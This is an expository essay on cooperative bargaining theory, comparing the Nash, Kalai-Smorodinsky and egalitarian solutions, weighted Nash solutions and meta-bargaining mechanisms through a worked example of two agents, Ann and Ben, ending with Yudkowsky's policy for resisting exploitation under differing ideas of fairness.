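The proof for this solution uses a smaller problem, whereas Nash's uses a larger one. Dividing Ann's utility by 12 and Ben's by 8 makes each agent's highest feasible utility 1. We can then consider a smaller feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (4/7, 4/7) and (0, 1). All of it is available to Ann and Ben if, as Kıbrıs assumes, agents can throw utility away. The smaller set is symmetric, so its solution is (4/7, 4/7). Expanding it to the real feasible set leaves each agent's highest feasible utility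 at 1, so monotonicity implies that neither agent loses. Since (4/7, 4/7) is also on the real frontier, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution is still (4/7, 4/7).

The Nash solution violates monotonicity, sometimes in a way that Ben would find hard to accept. Suppose that Ann's favourite is at first worth (12, 0), and that there is also a compromise worth (6, 5). The Nash solution is the compromise. Now suppose Ann's favourite improves so that Ben gets 2 from it. This restores the original frontier, where the compromise is no better than a coin toss between the favourites, and the Nash solution moves to (8, 4). Ben drops from 5 to 4, although the only change was that one outcome became better for him. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same improvement helps both of them a little.

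*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when one agent is in the better position. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is based on the idea that agents who could each hope for the same maximum deserve equal shares.

### Equal gains

Individual monotonicity still allows an agent to lose when new options appear. If Ann's best plan is worth (8, 4), each agent's highest possible utility is 8, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 5⅓ each. If Ann then discovers the plan worth (12, 2), her highest possible utility rises to 12 and Ben's share falls from 5⅓ to about 4.57, so he has a reason to discourage her from looking.

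Strong monotonicity rules this out by requiring that no agent lose when the feasible set grows, but it requires giving up scale invariance. Kalai's egalitarian solution of 1977 gives both agents the largest possible equal gains over disagreement, which for Ann and Ben means (16/3, 16/3). The proof uses a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (16/3, 16/3). Symmetry and efficiency imply that the solution for the square is the far corner, and strong monotonicity extends this result to the full feasible set.

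| Options besides disagreement | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) and (0, 8) | (8, 4) | (6.86, 4.57) | (5.33, 5.33) |
| (12, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 8) | (6, 5) | (6.67, 4.44) | (5.33, 5.33) |
| (8, 4) and (0, 8) | (8, 4) | (5.33, 5.33) | (5.33, 5.33) |

The egalitarian solution can be wasteful. If the only possible deal is worth 4 to Ann and 10 to Ben, it gives each agent 4, even though Ben could get 6 more without Ann losing anything. Its axioms therefore include only a weak form of Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome only if another would make both agents better off.

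A more basic difficulty is that the egalitarian solution requires comparing the agents' gains. Halving Ann's numbers changes which lottery gives her and Ben equal utility, so this solution depends on the units, while the other two select the same lotteries. Kıbrıs explains that the egalitarian rule treats the agents' utilities as comparable, and so as more than representations of their preferences. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, concludes that the rule is hard to justify as a description of behaviour and that strong monotonicity is too demanding. An arbitrator could justify the rule more easily. If Ann and Ben have an independent measure of their gains, such as money or hours saved, they may want equal gains. But they would first have to agree on the measure, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale.

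Scale invariance has its own drawback, because utilities reflect attitudes to risk as well as how much people want things. In the European Union's tariff negotiation, if the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select a tariff of one half. If the candidate is instead averse to risk, with utility √t, the tariff falls to one third under the Nash solution and to about 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs cites a general result that an agent does better under either solution when its opponent is more averse to risk. The candidate can avoid this loss by misreporting its utility. If it reports t instead of √t, the Nash tariff returns to one half. When two agents divide a single good by the Nash solution and everybody knows that both want more of it, each does best to report as little risk aversion as possible, and each ends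 up with half of the good. It isn't clear that a timid person deserves less than a bold one, and there is no justification for this in either rule, since both are applied to the utilities as given.

### Independence or monotonicity

The case for independence is strongest when a single decision-maker chooses. Vartiainen compares the axiom to a standard consistency test for individual choice. Someone who picks the fish from a long menu shouldn't switch to the soup because the chicken has run out. Vartiainen considers the axiom particularly suitable for an arbitrator. The comparison also supports using it for a joint agent, which will act as a single decision-maker. The case is weaker in negotiation, because an option that nobody takes can still strengthen someone's bargaining position. If Ann could have had 12, it is easier for her to hold out for 7.

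Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains the objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives in terms of bargaining power. Removing options can shift the balance of power, and independence prevents the outcome from reflecting that shift. The objection no longer applies if there is already an accepted measure of how good an outcome is for the group, because the best outcome by that measure is still the best when worse ones are removed. In that case, Nakamura thinks scale invariance is the axiom to question. If Nash's independence axiom is kept and scale invariance is replaced with a weaker condition, the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions all belong to a single family.

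So the right axiom depends on what Ann and Ben think their unused options are for. If Ann's favourite outcome gives her leverage, or measures how much she gives up in a compromise, then losing it should leave her worse off. If it is just one of the outcomes the joint agent may choose, losing it should matter only if the joint agent would have chosen it.

The Nash solution can also be derived without independence. Vartiainen presents a theorem by the economist Terje Lensberg that relies on problems with more than two agents. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third partner, Carl, reach an agreement. Carl takes his share and leaves, and Ann and Ben reconsider how to divide what remains. Lensberg's stability axiom says that Ann's and Ben's shares should stay the same. Only the Nash solution satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and the requirements that names don't matter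 and that small changes in the problem have small effects. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't satisfy the stability axiom in general, because the most Ann could get with Carl's share fixed may differ from the most she could get before.

All these axioms compare different problems, so two people who face only one problem have less reason to accept them. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, considers a single problem and asks which agreement would be easiest to uphold as a social norm. In his model, two people divide a dollar and either may try to grab more than the norm allows. If every attempt fails with the same probability and whoever fails gets nothing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the easiest norm to uphold.

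For example, at (8, 4) Ben gets half of his best payoff, so he is tempted to seize his favourite outcome unless the attempt would fail at least half the time. At (48/7, 32/7), each gets four-sevenths of their best payoff, and a failure rate of 3 in 7 is enough to deter both. Other ways of punishing violations lead to the Nash solution or to an equal division of the money. Tatur therefore makes the choice of solution depend on how a society enforces its agreements. This is useful if Ann and Ben worry about cheating, but much less so if they have already handed control to a joint agent that neither can override.

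### Weighted bargaining

Symmetry is the axiom that gives Ann and Ben equal standing. If we drop it but keep Nash's other three, we get a family of solutions that maximise

xᵃ y¹⁻ᵃ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. These are the weighted Nash solutions, and the exponents a and 1 − a measure how much the rule favours each agent. When a is one half, the formula is the square root of the ordinary product, so the result is the Nash solution.

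On Ann and Ben's frontier, y = (16 − x)/2, so the maximum is where a/x = (1 − a)/(16 − x). This gives Ann 16a and Ben 8(1 − a). These formulas hold until a reaches three-quarters. Ann then gets her favourite outcome, so a higher exponent can't give her more.

| Solution | Ann and Ben get | Chance of Ann's favourite | Ann's exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 4) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (48/7, 32/7) | 4/7 | 3/7 |
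| Egalitarian | (16/3, 16/3) | 4/9 | 1/3 |

Ann and Ben can therefore treat their disagreement over the three solutions as one over a single number. Weighted sums could only select one of the favourites or leave the whole frontier tied, while exponents can reach every point in between. The match between solutions and exponents holds only for this problem. When Ann's favourite is worth (12, 0) and the compromise (6, 5) is available, the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome corresponds to an exponent of 5/9 instead of 3/7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution follows a different principle, and no fixed exponent reproduces it in every problem.

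Equal exponents can give the two favourites unequal chances, depending on the disagreement point. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) proves that with two options and a disagreement point that gives each party its worst available utility, the weighted Nash solution picks each party's favourite with a probability equal to that party's exponent. If Ben were sure of 2 even without a deal, the disagreement point would be (0, 2), and the Nash solution would be a fair coin toss, worth 6 to Ann and 5 to Ben. With disagreement at (0, 0), the 2 units that Ben gets from Ann's favourite count as a gain for him, which raises the chance of that favourite to 2 in 3.

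How much the exponents matter depends on the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a problem with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and disagreement at (0, 0). Any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 selects the compromise, so two parties with very different views about who should count for more could still agree on what to do. Ann and Ben's frontier, however, is straight, so every change in the exponent up to three-quarters changes the outcome.

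### Where exponents might come from

Exponents are usually interpreted as measures of bargaining power, but that label doesn't explain them. One possible explanation is patience. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two agents take turns making offers until one of them accepts. An agent who refuses an offer must wait a round to make the next one. If each round of delay makes any deal worth 10 per cent less to both Ann and Ben, each accepts any offer that gives them at least 90 per cent of what they could get by making the next offer themselves. Ann would therefore offer (8.42, 3.79), Ben would offer (7.58, 4.21), and whoever receives the first offer accepts it.

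These two offers lie on either side of (8, 4). They have the same product, about 31.9, because Ann's offer gives her more and Ben less than his offer does, by the same factor. As the rounds get shorter, the two offers move together and can only meet where the product is largest, so in the limit equally patient agents reach the Nash solution.

If one of them is less patient, they reach a weighted Nash solution. Vartiainen derives the exponents from the agents' discount rates, which measure how fast a delayed benefit loses value for them. Ann's exponent is Ben's rate divided by the sum of both rates. If Ann discounts the future at 4 per cent a year and Ben at 3 per cent, her exponent is 3/7 and they reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. If her rate is twice his, her exponent is one third and they get equal gains. This is a good account of what impatient people will settle for, but it is less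 convincing as a standard of fairness, since Ann may be impatient only because she is poor.

*Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) models bargaining using the agents' perception instead of their patience. Under Weber's law, from the psychology of the senses, people notice a change only if it exceeds some fixed percentage of what they started with. In the model, Ann keeps raising her demand as long as she notices the increase and Ben doesn't notice his corresponding loss. When both thresholds are small, the outcome is a weighted Nash solution, even though the model doesn't assume independence, and whoever notices smaller changes has the larger exponent. If Ann noticed changes of 4 per cent and Ben changes of 3 per cent, her exponent would again be 3/7. With larger thresholds, the outcome may not be a weighted Nash solution at all. Differences in perception, like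 differences in patience, explain unequal results but don't show that Ann and Ben should accept them.

Kalai's replication argument of 1977 has a better claim to fairness, because it gets unequal exponents out of equal treatment. Suppose Ann negotiates for three people with her preferences and Ben for four people with his. If everyone on the same side gets the same utility, the ordinary Nash solution for all seven people maximises

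x · x · x · y · y · y · y = x³y⁴.

This picks the same outcome as exponents of 3/7 and 4/7, so Ann's exponent is her side's share of the people involved. The argument suits delegates who speak for groups of different sizes. If Ann and Ben speak only for themselves, both exponents are one half, and the result is the Nash solution.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same arithmetic for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent. The exponents of identical bargainers add up, so splitting a theory into two copies and dividing the confidence between them doesn't change the outcome. But when the exponents are head counts, a side gains influence with each person it recruits who shares its preferences, so agents who use Kalai's argument need to agree on who counts as a separate party.

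### Weights that depend on the outcome

Recent work tries to weaken the independence axiom. Peitler points out that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy a weaker version. He still rejects both, because they can require an arbitrator to prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. Nakamura studies a weak version that applies only when the highest utility available is the same for every agent, both before and after the feasible set shrinks. Removing Ann's favourite outcome lowers the highest utility available to her but not to Ben, so the axiom no longer applies and the chosen outcome can move against her.

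Nakamura shows which solutions satisfy this axiom along with scale invariance, equal treatment, efficiency and continuity. Each still maximises a weighted product, but the weights depend on the outcome. He describes the procedure as an arbitrator consulting a panel of experts. The experts divide each agent's utility by the highest utility that agent could get. For each outcome, each expert calculates the weighted product under many pairs of exponents, raises the result for pairs the expert finds less reasonable, and reports the lowest result. This makes the experts averse to inequality, since the lowest result tends to come from exponents that favour whoever is doing worse. The arbitrator is an optimist who scores each outcome by the highest report and chooses the outcome with the highest score.

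With a single expert who accepts only equal exponents, this procedure yields the Nash solution. If the expert instead finds all exponents equally reasonable, the lowest product puts all the weight on the agent with the smaller fraction of their best. The arbitrator therefore maximizes that fraction, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Some solutions fall between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes. Suppose the only expert considers any exponent for Ann from 0.45 to 0.55. At (8, 4), Ann has two-thirds of her best and Ben has half of his, so the weighted product of these fractions is lowest when Ann's exponent is 0.45. The same is true of every outcome where Ann has the larger fraction. Among these outcomes, the product with exponent 0.45 is highest when Ann gets 16 × 0.45 = 7.2, so the solution is (7.2, 4.4). If the expert's range extends down to 3/7 or below, the solution is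 the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. The argument over independence then becomes a question of how wide a range of exponents is reasonable. That is easier to discuss than an abstract axiom, but the theorem doesn't determine the right range, and Nakamura considers the full family too broad.

Nakada and Nakamura divide independence differently, into two requirements for rules that may select several outcomes at once. First, an outcome selected from a set must also be selected from any subset that contains it. Second, if the rule selects two outcomes from a set, it must select both or neither when the set grows. Unlike most critics, who object to the first requirement, Nakada and Nakamura object to the second. Suppose an arbitrator can't decide between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total. A new outcome then appears that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower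 total than the unequal one. It would be natural to drop the equal outcome and keep the unequal one, but the second requirement forbids this.

Weakening that demand produces solutions that can accept several outcomes. In one important case, the arbitrator considers a range of exponents and rejects an outcome only if some other outcome has a higher weighted product for every exponent in the range. If Ann and Ben agree that her exponent should be between one third and one half, this rule rejects both of their favourite outcomes but keeps every frontier outcome that gives Ann between 5⅓ and 8, including the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes. To choose among these, Ann and Ben would have to narrow the range further or bargain over which solution to use.

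## Procedures that start from each agent's own idea of fairness

If Ann and Ben bargain over which solution to use, they face the same conflict again. Of the three solutions, the Nash solution is the best for Ann and the worst for Ben, so she has a reason to find Nash's axioms convincing and he has a reason to find fault with them. An arbitrator couldn't end this argument, because she would have to prefer some set of axioms herself, and whoever lost by her choice could point to another respectable set. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* alone lists six classical solutions and refers readers to surveys for others.

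Agents who share an ideal of fairness may not agree on an outcome either. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe in equality. If equality means equal gains over the disagreement point, they get 5⅓ each. If it means equal sacrifices from the best each could get, which is 12 for Ann and 8 for Ben, each gives up 4 and the outcome is (8, 4). Two sincere egalitarians can therefore be as far apart as a supporter of the Nash solution and a supporter of equal gains.

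*A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris, Subiza and Marco, 1995) starts from this kind of disagreement. Each agent has its own notion of a just outcome, and when these notions differ, the agents need a procedure for reaching a compromise. An agent's fair point is the outcome it regards as fair in a given problem. If Ann believes in the Nash solution and Ben in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, her fair point is (8, 4) and his is (6.86, 4.57).

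Meta-bargaining is the study of procedures that start from each agent's own idea of fairness. A meta-bargaining mechanism takes a bargaining problem and the solution each agent favours, and returns one outcome. Agents submit whole solutions, not just the points they consider fair in the original problem, because many mechanisms create new bargaining problems along the way and apply the same solutions to them.

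### Cutting back demands

Van Damme (1986) introduced the idea in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. In his mechanism, each agent names a solution and demands the utility that solution would give it. If the two demands are compatible, both agents can have what they asked for. If they aren't, the mechanism removes every outcome that gives an agent more than it just demanded. The agents then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes to get new demands, and the process repeats.

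Ann names the Nash solution and demands 8. Ben names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands 4.57. They can't both get what they demand, because Ben can get at most 4 when Ann gets 8. So the mechanism removes all outcomes worth more than 8 to Ann or more than 4.57 to Ben, and they try again.

| Round | Most that Ann and Ben can get | Ann demands (Nash) | Ben demands (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
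| 1 | 12 and 8 | 8 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 8 and 4.57 | 8 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 8 and 4.27 | 8 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 8 and 4.13 | 8 | 4.06 |

Ann's demand stays the same because her fair point, (8, 4), remains feasible after every cut and so, by independence of irrelevant alternatives, remains the Nash solution. Ben's solution gives both agents the same fraction of their best payoffs, so it changes whenever those payoffs change. The first cut lowers Ann's best payoff by a third and Ben's by 43 per cent, and every later cut lowers only Ben's. His demand exceeds 4 by 4/7, then by 4/15, 4/31 and 4/63, and tends to 4. The demands therefore converge to the Nash outcome, even though Ben applies his own solution throughout.

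### Why naming the Nash solution pays

Van Damme treats the choice of a solution as a move in a game, where each agent names whichever solution serves it best. He proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both agents name it, neither could do better by naming another.

Suppose Ann names the Nash solution. As long as Ben demands 4 or more, (8, 4) stays feasible, so Ann keeps demanding 8 and Ben can't get more than 4. If he demands less than 4, he gets less than 4. He therefore can't gain by naming a different solution, and the same reasoning applies to Ann.

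The other half of the theorem is that only the Nash solution has this property. Any alternative must differ from it in at least one problem. Both select outcomes on the Pareto frontier, so one agent does better at the Nash outcome there. If both agents were going to name the alternative, that agent could switch to the Nash solution and hold out until the other's demand came down. For example, if Ann and Ben both named the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ann would get 6.86, but she could get 8 by switching.

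The argument relies on the other agent's demand falling far enough. According to Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, the convergence holds under conditions related to risk aversion. It needs independence only for the cuts that the mechanism makes, and van Damme accordingly proves that a much weaker condition, recursivity, can replace independence among Nash's axioms. This answers part of the usual criticism of the Nash solution, because someone who rejects independence as a general principle may still accept it for outcomes that neither agent claims any longer.

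The Nash solution doesn't always favour Ann. In the earlier version of their problem, where her favourite is worth (12, 0) and a compromise worth (6, 5) is available, the Nash solution is better for Ben than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so he benefits from naming it. If Ann names Kalai-Smorodinsky, her demand falls from 6.67 to 6.32 to 6.15 and tends to 6, and Ben gets 5.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan mention an older process of mutual compromises, studied by the economist Frederik Zeuthen and later by Harsanyi, that also ends at the Nash solution. In Zeuthen's process, each agent works out what share of its own claim it would lose by accepting the other's proposal, and the agent that would lose the smaller share concedes. If Ann proposes (8, 4) and Ben proposes (6.86, 4.57), Ann would lose 1/7 of her claim by giving in and Ben would lose only 1/8 of his, so Ben makes the next concession.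 The agent who must concede is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains, here 31.3 against 32, so the process moves towards the outcome with the largest product.

### Which views of fairness the theorem allows

Van Damme lets the agents name only solutions that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity requires that no agent do worse because its opponent is more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions meet all four conditions. The egalitarian solution isn't scale invariant, so Ben can't name it even if he believes in equal gains. Ann can't name a rule that gives her more because she did most of the work, since it would violate symmetry.

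These conditions leave less room for disagreement than they seem to. If Ann's favourite were worth nothing to Ben, the frontier would run straight from (12, 0) to (0, 8). A change of units would make this problem symmetric, so every permitted solution would select the midpoint, (6, 4). Ann's actual utility function differs only in that it rises faster as Ben gives up utility, reaches 12 when he still has 2, and then stays level. This shape means she is more risk-averse, so by risk sensitivity every permitted solution gives Ben at least 4 in the actual problem. The same comparison with the roles exchanged shows that Ann gets at least 6.

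So every permitted view of fairness puts Ann and Ben somewhere between (6, 5) and (8, 4). Van Damme proves that the outcomes the permitted solutions select always form a connected set that includes its end points, which on a frontier like this one is an unbroken stretch. The Nash outcome is (8, 4), so when the mechanism leads to it, Ann gets as much as any permitted view could give her, and Ben gets as little. In the version with the compromise, the permitted outcomes run from (6, 5) to (7.2, 4), and the Nash outcome is (6, 5), the best of them for Ben. In both versions the Nash outcome is at one end of the range, so a mechanism that leads to it doesn't find a middle way between two ideas of fairness.

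The restriction also helps prevent deadlock. Without it, Ben could name a rule that always gives him his best outcome. He would demand 8 in the first round and, because the mechanism removes only outcomes worth more to him than that, in every later round too. Ann would also stay at 8, and the two demands would never become compatible.

*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restriction by letting agents name any bargaining solution. Trockel's version of the game works for any number of agents and still justifies the Nash solution, which makes the result much harder to dismiss as a product of the axioms van Damme imposed. But the agents still choose solutions strategically, so the result still concerns what it is in their interest to say about fairness.

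### Outcomes that waste something

Van Damme's mechanism can also produce an inefficient outcome when the agents are generous. Suppose Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben names the Nash solution, each choosing the rule that is better for the other. Ann demands 6.86 and Ben demands 4. The demands are compatible, and once the mechanism has removed all payoffs above them, (6.86, 4) is the best outcome left for both. But this point is below the frontier of the original problem, which includes both (6.86, 4.57) and (8, 4).

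Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, raises this objection. It hardly matters if we think of the agents as strategic, because generous agents of this kind are making a mistake and the equilibrium is efficient. But Naeve-Steinweg treats the mechanism as a cooperative way of combining two given opinions. A failure of Pareto optimality is then serious, because the joint agent wastes part of the gain whenever its founders are generous. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified mechanism that avoids the problem and keeps van Damme's conclusion about the Nash solution.

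### Building up from what both accept

Another way to avoid the waste is to treat a point like (6.86, 4) as a guarantee and bargain over what remains. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure of this kind, which they call the Minimal Agreement Procedure. Each stage improves the disagreement point, and these points converge to a point on the Pareto frontier. Van Damme's mechanism instead lowers the maximum the agents may claim.

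One simple rule of this type, used here only as an illustration, guarantees each agent the lower of the two utilities that the proposals would give it, then repeats the bargaining from that point. Suppose Ann proposes the Nash solution, (8, 4), and Ben proposes the egalitarian solution, (5.33, 5.33). Ben's proposal gives Ann at least 5.33 and Ann's gives Ben at least 4, so the new disagreement point is (5.33, 4). From there the Nash solution selects (6.67, 4.67) and the egalitarian solution selects (6.22, 4.89), which makes the next disagreement point (6.22, 4.67). Each round closes five-sixths of the gap between the proposals, and they converge to (6.4, 4.8).

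Under this rule, both agents' views affect the result. If Ben again favors the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the guarantee is (6.86, 4), and both solutions then divide the rest the same way, giving (7.43, 4.29). Van Damme's mechanism gave (8, 4) for the same two opinions. The rule also gives (7.43, 4.29) if Ann and Ben exchange opinions, so they don't get less for being generous.

The rule does give agents a reason to exaggerate. Ben gets 4.29 by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 4.8 by naming the egalitarian one, whatever he really thinks is fair. Ann can gain even more if she is allowed to name a solution that always gives her the best outcome still available. If Ben names the egalitarian solution, her guarantee rises from 5.33 to 7.56 to 9.04 and tends to 12, while his stays at 2. If Ben also names a solution that always gives him his best available outcome, the guarantees stay at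 (0, 2). So this rule, too, works only if something limits which solutions the agents may name.

*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) describes a step-by-step procedure that allows extreme claims. Each agent has a unique dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other does. That strategy is to name its own dictatorial solution, the rule that gives it its best payoff and leaves the other agent with only its disagreement utility. When both agents do this, the outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution. *Axiomatization of the discrete Raiffa solution* (Trockel, 2015) traces this solution to Howard Raiffa, who introduced it in the early 1950s as one of four "arbitration schemes".

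The discrete Raiffa solution repeatedly averages the two agents' extreme claims. Ann's dictatorial outcome is (12, 0) and Ben's is (0, 8), so their average is (6, 4). With (6, 4) as the new disagreement point, Ann's best outcome is (8, 4) and Ben's is (6, 5). The average of these, (7, 4.5), is on the frontier, so the process stops there. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on either agent's idea of fairness, and Ann and Ben would have reached the same point if each had believed in the other's favourite solution.

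Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, keep the interpretation of solutions as "notions of fairness and equity". Their mechanism, Unanimous-Concession, settles the agents' disagreement through concessions, and they justify it by its axioms rather than by how strategic agents would use it. When the two agents judge by a matched pair of egalitarian criteria, the mechanism selects the Nash solution. The Nash solution is then a compromise between two sincere egalitarian views, whereas van Damme's support for it relies on agents naming it for selfish reasons.

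### Choosing a procedure

Meta-bargaining procedures are open to the same objection that first motivated them, that no outside rule is neutral. The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only equilibrium in every problem. Chun's mechanism, like van Damme's, can produce inefficient outcomes. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes this without changing which solution is selected. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's mechanism in another way, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem.

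| Procedure | What strategic agents reach | Ann and Ben get |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's mechanism, and Trockel's universal version | Nash | (8, 4) |
| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging mechanism | Discrete Raiffa | (7, 4.5) |
| Chun's mechanism, and its repaired version | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.86, 4.57) |
| The further modification of Chun's mechanism | Egalitarian | (5.33, 5.33) |

Ann will argue for van Damme's mechanism and Ben for the last mechanism, with the same stakes as when they argued about solutions. A result such as van Damme's can't show that the Nash solution is fairest, because a designer who prefers a different solution can look for a mechanism that favours it.

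Ann and Ben can still compare the mechanisms on grounds other than who wins. A mechanism that wastes part of the gain is worse than a repaired version with the same equilibrium. A mechanism whose equilibrium is the egalitarian solution needs a common unit for the agents' utilities, which Ann and Ben don't have. Objections like these rule out some mechanisms, but several remain.

Letting the parties settle part of the procedure themselves may also help. *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (Barberà 2021) proposes three mechanisms built on shortlists, where one party names a fixed number of candidates and the other picks one of them. Methods of this kind are already used to appoint Supreme Court justices. In Barberà's mechanisms, the two parties help determine who draws up the shortlist and how long it is.

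The length of the shortlist affects the outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben consider five lotteries, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of Ann's favourite. If Ann must shortlist two, she lists 75 and 100, and Ben picks 75. If she must shortlist four, she leaves out 0, and Ben picks 25. If she must shortlist three, she lists 50, 75 and 100, and Ben picks the fair coin, worth (6, 5). They reach the same result if Ben shortlists three and Ann picks. With a shortlist of three, neither has a reason to compete for the role of proposer, so they may agree on the procedure even though they disagree about the outcome.

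A shortlist also requires only that each party can rank the options, so the units and zeros of their utilities don't matter. The list of candidates is the weak point, because Ann would like to add several lotteries close to 100 per cent to move the middle of the list towards her favourite. Barberà reports that his mechanisms are robust to the strategic inclusion of candidates.

### Sincere and strategic reports

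The simplest way to combine two ideas of fairness is to average them. The following example is an illustration, not a mechanism from the literature. Suppose Ann believes in the Nash solution and Ben in the egalitarian one. In the weighted Nash solution, their views correspond to exponents for Ann of 1/2 and 1/3. The average is 5/12, which gives them (6.67, 4.67). Because the frontier is straight, this is the same as tossing a coin to decide whose fair point to use. On a curved frontier, the coin toss could leave both agents below the frontier because it averages the outcomes, while averaging the exponents would keep them on it.

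If both reports are honest, this is an attractive compromise, because each agent's view has the same influence and a small change in either view makes a small change in the outcome. However, Ann gains by lying. If she reports an exponent of 3/4, the exponent at which she gets her favourite outcome, the average rises to 13/24 and she gets 8.67, which is more than she believes she deserves. Ben's best reply is to report 0, the exponent at which he gets his favourite outcome.

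When both report their extremes, the average is 3/8 and they get (6, 5). If the rules let Ann report any exponent up to 1, she reports 1 and Ben reports 0, and they get the Nash outcome, (8, 4). The two results differ only because the rules accept different ranges of exponents, and the agents' real views have no effect on either result.

Van Damme's mechanism has a similar problem, although nobody exaggerates there. A strategic agent names the Nash solution whatever it believes is fair, and if both agents know the theorem, they agree in the first round. The mechanism then gives Ann and Ben a reason to adopt the Nash solution, but it collects no information about what either of them thinks is fair. If only one of them is strategic, the sincere one loses out. If Ben sincerely names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution while Ann names the Nash solution for her own benefit, he ends up with 4, the same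 as if he had accepted the Nash solution at once.

A fixed third number can remove part of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the rule takes the median of Ann's exponent, Ben's exponent and a number chosen in advance, such as 5/12. An agent that only wants the outcome to be as close as possible to its own fair point has no reason to lie, because reporting a more extreme number either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from what the agent wants. But an agent that only wants more utility will still report an extreme. If both do, the median is the number chosen in advance, which is the kind of outside rule the procedure was meant to replace.

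Ann and Ben are more likely to report sincerely if they choose their solutions before they know which problems they will face. Ann then can't choose the Nash solution just because it favours her on this frontier, since it would favour Ben in the version with the compromise. This works only if the rules also require solutions to be symmetric. Otherwise, Ann could name a solution that favours her in every problem.

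## Refusing unfair offers without blocking all agreement

Meta-bargaining requires Ann and Ben to agree on a mechanism, and many mechanisms reward them for hiding what they think is fair. Without a mechanism, each can still use their own fair point to decide which offers to accept.

The simplest policy is flat refusal, where an agent turns down anything that gives it less than its fair point. This stops Ben from pressuring Ann into an unfair deal, but it fails if they honestly disagree about what is fair. If Ann believes in the Nash solution, she insists on 8, and if Ben believes in equal gains, he insists on 5.33. No feasible outcome gives them both, so they get (0, 0). The forum post *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* has a similar example about food, in which the taller player thinks taller people should get more and the heavier player thinks heavier people should.

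Ann and Ben therefore need a policy that still allows a deal when they disagree about what is fair, but gives neither of them a reason to invent a more self-serving idea of fairness.

### Accepting less when the other side also gets less

Yudkowsky (2013) proposed such a policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play four times. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents can read each other's source code, so each knows how the other will respond to an offer.

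Suppose the players are Ann and Ben. They get (8, 8) if both defect in every round and (12, 12) if both cooperate in every round, which Ann considers fair. Now suppose Ben will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that Ann cooperates in all four. The result would be (9, 14). Ann would get more than the 8 from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks she should obviously refuse. If her code showed that she would accept, Ben would have no reason to offer her anything better.

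An agent is exploitable if it accepts less than it would get at its fair point while the other agent gets more than it would there. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept less only if the other agent also gets less than it would at that point.

Now suppose Ben honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The figures are only an illustration, since in the repeated game Ben can get at most 12⅔ when Ann gets 11.) Ann refuses (11, 13) and Ben refuses (12, 12), for the same reason. But they can both accept (10, 11), which is better for both than (8, 8). Compared with Ann's fair point, she gets 10 instead of 12 and Ben gets 11 instead of 12. Compared with Ben's, he gets 11 instead of 13 and Ann gets 10 instead of 11.

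This removes the reward for a skewed idea of fairness. If Ben only pretended to think (11, 13) was fair, he would get 1 less than the 12 he could have had by agreeing with Ann. If he is sincere, he loses just as much, but he can see that Ann hasn't gained from what he regards as her mistake.

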